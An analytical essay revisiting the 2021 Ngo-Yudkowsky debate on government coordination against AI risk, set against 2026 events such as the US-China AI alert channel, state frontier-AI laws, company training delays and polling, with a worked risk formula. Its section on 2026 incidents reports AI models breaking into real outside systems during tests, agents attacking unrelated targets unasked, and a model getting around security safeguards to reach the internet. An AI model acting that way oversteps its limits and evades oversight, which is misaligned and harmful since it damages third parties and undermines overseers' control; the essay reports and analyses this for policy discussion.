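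Talks between the United States and China have gone further than Yudkowsky expected. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each country would be able to alert the other directly to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

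This is more than a discussion between two cabinet officials, and its form is very close to the hot line that Yudkowsky thought governments could no longer install, but it is less clear what it will do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A hot line also helps most when both sides want to avoid the same outcome and know roughly what leads to it. American and Soviet leaders knew what a missile launch meant, but nobody has said which kind of AI incident would make Washington or Beijing stop a training run.

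The two presidents also want different things from AI policy. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's statement is weak evidence of commitment too, since China is racing to build the same technology. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation unlikely anytime soon. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

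### Binding rules and their enforcement

The binding US rules on the most advanced AI have come from states. The dates and duties below are from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
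| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

These laws are preparation made before any catastrophe, which Yudkowsky's unqualified "They don't" did not allow for. It is harder to say whether they are better than his more careful forecast predicted. Governments also had rules for pandemics before 2020. The International Health Regulations required countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency, and many countries had written plans. Yudkowsky's comparison was about preparation that works, and reporting duties didn't prevent the failures of 2020.

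Most enforcement has yet to begin. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but its law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine comes to less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The duties in the table concern disclosure and auditing, so a company can meet all of them and still train a model as powerful as it likes. The most strictly enforced rules so far are the chip export controls, which the United States adopted mainly to stay ahead of China.

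The European Union passed the first general AI law and then postponed part of it. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The delay has limited relevance to AGI, since those duties mostly concern uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and the separate duties for makers of the largest general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. But it shows how readily governments loosen AI rules when businesses complain about the cost.

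Only one American proposal comes near the measures on Ngo's scale. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Congress has not passed it. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

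### What followed the incidents of 2026

Ngo's forecast relied on compelling examples of misalignment, and several emerged in 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN reported a similar case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

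Amodei was more worried by an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without being asked to, a large group of agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The state laws were not a response to any of this. California and New York had passed theirs in 2025, and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month Anthropic began its disclosures. Most of what followed was talk and voluntary action. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, and a few days later Trump and Xi agreed on their alert channel at a summit. ABC News reported that the companies' warnings had helped lead to the summit. The White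 House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response.

This reaction is faster than the one governments had before the mortgage crisis, which supports Ngo's view that concrete examples get attention, but it is much smaller than their response to COVID. The incidents may have been too mild, since millions of people died of COVID and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed a break-in during a test. Incidents bad enough to produce a response as large as the one to COVID may also leave less time to carry it out.

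### Companies slowing themselves down

AI companies reacted more than Congress did. On 12 September, within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. This followed Amodei's essay, which proposed a plan in three parts:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
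2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support, so the September endorsements were not a binding agreement to slow down.

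The first part has begun. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators could notice a company breaking its promises, which nobody could do after the Seoul summit, but they have no power to stop it.

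Both companies have also delayed training. OpenAI did so in September after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model until at least January. Amodei said this was a precaution and not a reaction to an incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research improvements to later models. Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

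The companies give something up by delaying, but the delays are short. Anthropic's is at least six weeks, while Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that the company calling for a slower race is currently winning it.

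Amodei's change of mind is nevertheless good evidence for Ngo's second reason. He thought proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He now considers current models an almost endless source of insight into how AI goes wrong, and wants time to study them.

### Public opinion

Yudkowsky thought other countries would refuse an AI ban unless popular and elite opinion around the world shifted vastly against AI, and he said this was "not going to happen". Some of that shift has since happened. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC found that most adults in the United States thought AI was developing too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The heads of the leading AI companies now say much the same, which would have sounded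 far-fetched in 2021.

But people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anything as drastic as closing chip factories, and a poll of Americans doesn't measure opinion in the other countries that would have to join. President Trump doesn't share the concern. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in September. The next test will be in Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Amodei has asked for a federal law that sets a minimum standard and leaves states free to go further in most areas.

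## What the dispute does to the estimate of doom, then and now

By the end of September 2021, Ngo expected governments to put enough effort into the easiest of his three AI measures, but probably too little into the other two. Yudkowsky expected them to put too little into all three.

| Measure | Effort needed, on Ngo's scale | Did Ngo expect that much? | Yudkowsky's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China keep other countries from leading in AI | Banning chemical and biological weapons | Yes, he thought a COVID-level effort likely | Needs closer to a WW1 effort |
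| The US and China ban AI above a certain level of autonomy | Climate change | Plausible, but not likely | Needs a WW1 or WW2 effort |
| The US and China launch a joint AGI project | Project Apollo | No | Easier than the other two, but deeper cooperation than he expected |

In the document where he and Ngo exchanged comments, Yudkowsky wrote beside the entry for the Second World War that this level of effort "starts to buy significant amounts of time", but added that governments would not come near it before the world ended. As for the joint project, he had agreed on 14 September that his views ruled out deep cooperation between the United States and China before AI had caused any disasters. Such cooperation sounded to him like something that "has never happened".

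After becoming less optimistic about governance, Ngo ended the document by saying that he now thought AI risk was higher than he had believed. This fits his own scale, since the one measure he could count on would leave the United States and China free to build a misaligned AGI themselves. The ban on autonomous AI would have addressed his main worry much more directly, because most of his probability of catastrophe came from "open-ended" reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI for achieving long-term goals in a rich environment. But he thought governments would probably not make the effort the ban required.

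On the other hand, Ngo found Yudkowsky's arguments about "consequentialism", the kind of reasoning that lets a very capable AI plan around its supervisors, less convincing than he had expected. Ngo thought an AI trained only to answer questions might be bad at acting in the world, much as chimpanzees are fairly intelligent but bad at science because they didn't evolve to apply their intelligence to it. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher who commented on a draft, doubted the analogy because she thought predicting the world and influencing it were much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Yudkowsky asked which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without requiring dangerous machinery to answer them.

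Ngo's overall estimate of doom still went up, though he put no number on it and expected his views to remain unsettled while he studied specific proposals.

### Why coordination moves Yudkowsky's estimate less

Yudkowsky had put the chance of survival below 50% even if only two actors could ever build AGI, or if the US government had a ten-year lead. In either case, someone would still have to align an AGI or find another way to end the danger.

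In his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky put the chance that some unforeseen "miracle" would save humanity below 10%. He attributed much of this pessimism to how unprepared people were to take advantage of a miracle, and less to how unlikely a miracle was. Even on his view, then, a government that gained time and funded preparation could improve the odds somewhat.

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called alignment "lethally difficult" and said he was not asking for perfect or provable alignment. He also argued that if the powerful actors all held back, they would only delay the deadline, because weaker actors would eventually be able to build AGI too unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

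### When optimism about governments matters

A short calculation separates the political question from the technical one. Let g be the chance that governments buy enough time, s1 the chance of survival if they do, and s0 the chance of survival if they don't. Then:

risk = 1 − [g × s1 + (1 − g) × s0]

Neither man published figures for these quantities, so the numbers here are invented. Yudkowsky said that if he had a probability of rescue by miracle, he probably wouldn't publish it. Suppose s0 is 5%, s1 is 40% and g is 50%. The probability of survival is then 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225, so the risk is 77.5%. The table keeps s0 at 5% and varies s1 and g.

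| Chance that governments buy enough time (g) | Risk if s1 = 10% | Risk if s1 = 40% | Risk if s1 = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.5% | 91.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 63.5% | 27.5% |

When g changes, the risk changes by that amount multiplied by the difference between s1 and s0. Raising confidence in governments from 10% to 90% therefore lowers the risk by 60 percentage points in the last column but only 4 in the first. The middle column is closest to Yudkowsky's answers, because he put survival below 50% even in very favourable political conditions. Someone using that column's numbers would still put the risk at 60% even if they were certain that governments would act.

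People who are optimistic about alignment also expect governments to reduce the risk by less, at least in percentage points. If s0 is 70% and s1 is 90%, the same rise in g reduces the risk from 28% to 12%. Optimism about governments lowers the risk estimate most for someone who thinks alignment is too hard to solve in a hurry but likely to be solved with enough time.

The formula doesn't specify how much time is enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, whereas Yudkowsky said in 2023 that nobody would solve alignment in a few years. A two-year pause could therefore count as success on Amodei's view but make almost no difference on Yudkowsky's.

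Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues have recently estimated something like g. Their scenario, *AI 2040*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, has the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040 while researchers work on alignment. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual authors give this plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and they estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying the first figure by the remaining 52% gives roughly a 2–8% chance that a deal is made and lasts a decade. Governments could buy time in other ways, so g could be higher. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political transformation the policy needs.

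### Other researchers on coordination

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, was more optimistic than Yudkowsky for three reasons, only one of them political. Shah (2022) expected "some coordination to not do the most risky things". He also thought that imperfect safety methods might hold until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act, and that an AI might have good enough goals without much work on alignment. These last two reasons raise s0, so Shah could be wrong about governments and still be fairly hopeful. In his summary, Yudkowsky objected to the idea of using safer AI for alignment research because any AI that helped enough to matter would almost certainly be dangerous already. Shah thought the debate should have focused more on this claim.

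In March 2022, MIRI held an online discussion of the series, in which one commenter suspected that Ngo had answered excessive pessimism about governments with excessive optimism to balance it, without saying what he expected. Shah defended giving probabilities for many possible futures instead of describing a single main one. Another participant replied that several hopeful beliefs can be inconsistent with each other, and that the way to check is to describe at least one good outcome in detail. Ngo had reached a similar conclusion about his own views on governance.

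At the end of 2022, the AI forecaster Katja Grace asked whether people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too early. She satirised them as arrogant enough to think they might build a machine that could turn the world into a paradise, but too sensible to think they could coordinate large numbers of people. Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI for academia around 2017, agreed. He said that Uber drivers and academics in other fields easily understood the danger, and that safety researchers had planned more drastic actions because they assumed nobody else would act reasonably. Critch had earlier suggested that AI companies could demonstrate alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help with regulation. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had asked why this would lead to a joint ban when the world hadn't even banned gain-of-function research, an example Yudkowsky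 had also used against Ngo.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where the argument took place, denied that coordination had been taboo and said people proposed it all the time. He was more worried about what outsiders would do once they were convinced, because many of them had started building more capable AI. The pandemic had also made him less hopeful about working with the rest of the world.

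Critch was right that researchers had underestimated the public, judging by the polls and politicians' statements since then. But Habryka's objection was that alarm might not lead to useful action, and public concern alone doesn't show that it will.

### Yudkowsky since 2021

Yudkowsky's tone became even gloomier. In a half-joking April Fools' Day post in 2022, he announced that MIRI would now aim to help humanity "die with dignity", and measured dignity by improvements in the log odds of survival. By this measure, doubling a tiny chance of survival is worthwhile even if the chance is still tiny. This helps explain why he would work on something he expected to fail.

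In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs, which governments would enforce with airstrikes on data centres if necessary. The next day he told an interviewer that he had thought governments were very unlikely to adopt such a policy, but that his friends had kept telling him people outside the technology industry were open to it. "I assumed that this concept had no popular support. Maybe I assumed incorrectly," he said. He thought it would be foolish not even to say what ought to be done.

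Although Yudkowsky still thought everyone was going to die, he hoped researchers would use the time gained by a halt to find ways to make people more intelligent, since smarter people would have some chance of making things go well. For this reason, the halt he proposed would exempt AI that worked only on biology and had not trained on text from the internet.

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international ban. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that any other result would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death" (quoted in The Decoder, *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*). MIRI (2026) repeated in May that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present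 methods.

Campaigning for a treaty is consistent with forecasting that governments won't agree to one. In *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Seth Herd, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, interprets the campaign as the least hopeless option for people who think doom is about 99% likely. Yudkowsky's remarks in 2023 support this interpretation.

The campaign conflicts with some of what Yudkowsky told Ngo. In September 2021 he said nobody should try to monitor AGI projects yet, because the attempt would backfire. Eighteen months later he was publicly demanding something much more intrusive. He also admitted in 2023 that he might have misjudged the level of popular support, which he had cited in 2021 as one reason other countries would refuse a ban. Neither change shows that he now expects governments to succeed. He may have raised g slightly, but he has given no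 sign that he thinks it is large.

### Ngo since 2021

When Filan interviewed him in March 2022, Ngo was thinking about which warning signs people take seriously and which they dismiss. He didn't yet know whether COVID would lead to serious work on engineered pandemics or whether people would agree that it was bad and move on. He also thought that only a decision by regulators or governments could stop AI systems from taking over too much control, and he doubted that engineers could build such a limit into the technology.

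Ngo left OpenAI in November 2024. In his 2026 essay *What just happened?*, he harshly criticizes the alignment community, including his younger self. He writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company. He had accepted chief executive Sam Altman's argument that building AGI quickly was safer because it would leave fewer spare chips for a sudden jump in AI capabilities later. He stopped believing this when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

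The essay mainly accuses self-described alignment researchers of repeatedly speeding up AI. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, they scaled up language models and then trained them on human feedback, which made the models much more useful as products. Ngo calls this kind of failure "pessimization", the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He isn't certain that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he concludes that people with this record can't be trusted with great power.

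He applies the same suspicion to government. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to his writing, quotes him listing "trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously" among the strategies likely to repeat earlier mistakes. His 2021 scale had counted greater seriousness as more effort to reduce the risk. His later warning implies that more effort could increase the risk, for example if officials learn of a powerful technology and race to build it. The calculation above omits this possibility because g counts only successes. If government attention sometimes makes things worse, s0 falls as officials become more involved.

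The reply disagrees with him on this point, arguing that there are few other ways to restrain companies such as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which have shown little interest in voluntary limits.

Ngo writes that he is more excited about the movement to pause or stop AI than about the rest of the alignment community, largely because its members have shown more courage. But he thinks they aren't clear enough about politics to tell which strategies would concentrate power to the level of a dictatorship. Anyone proposing a treaty that lets two governments control the world's advanced chips would have to address that concern.

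He also objects that *AI 2040* assumes the United States and China will race unless an elaborate agreement stops them, and barely considers that they "could trust each other to do the reasonable thing". The reply answers that the United States and the Soviet Union went through the Cuban missile crisis before they signed even a limited test-ban treaty in 1963. It adds that when Anthropic adopted safety rules, hoping its competitors would follow, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted weaker ones and xAI didn't follow.

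This differs from Ngo's view in 2021, when he gave a good-faith joint project the highest probability on his list. But objecting that a scenario leaves out trust is different from predicting it, and he gives no new probability of catastrophe in the essay. He doesn't expect AI to improve itself explosively through software alone, and he advises other researchers to panic less about AGI arriving soon. Both remarks suggest that he still expects more time than Yudkowsky did.
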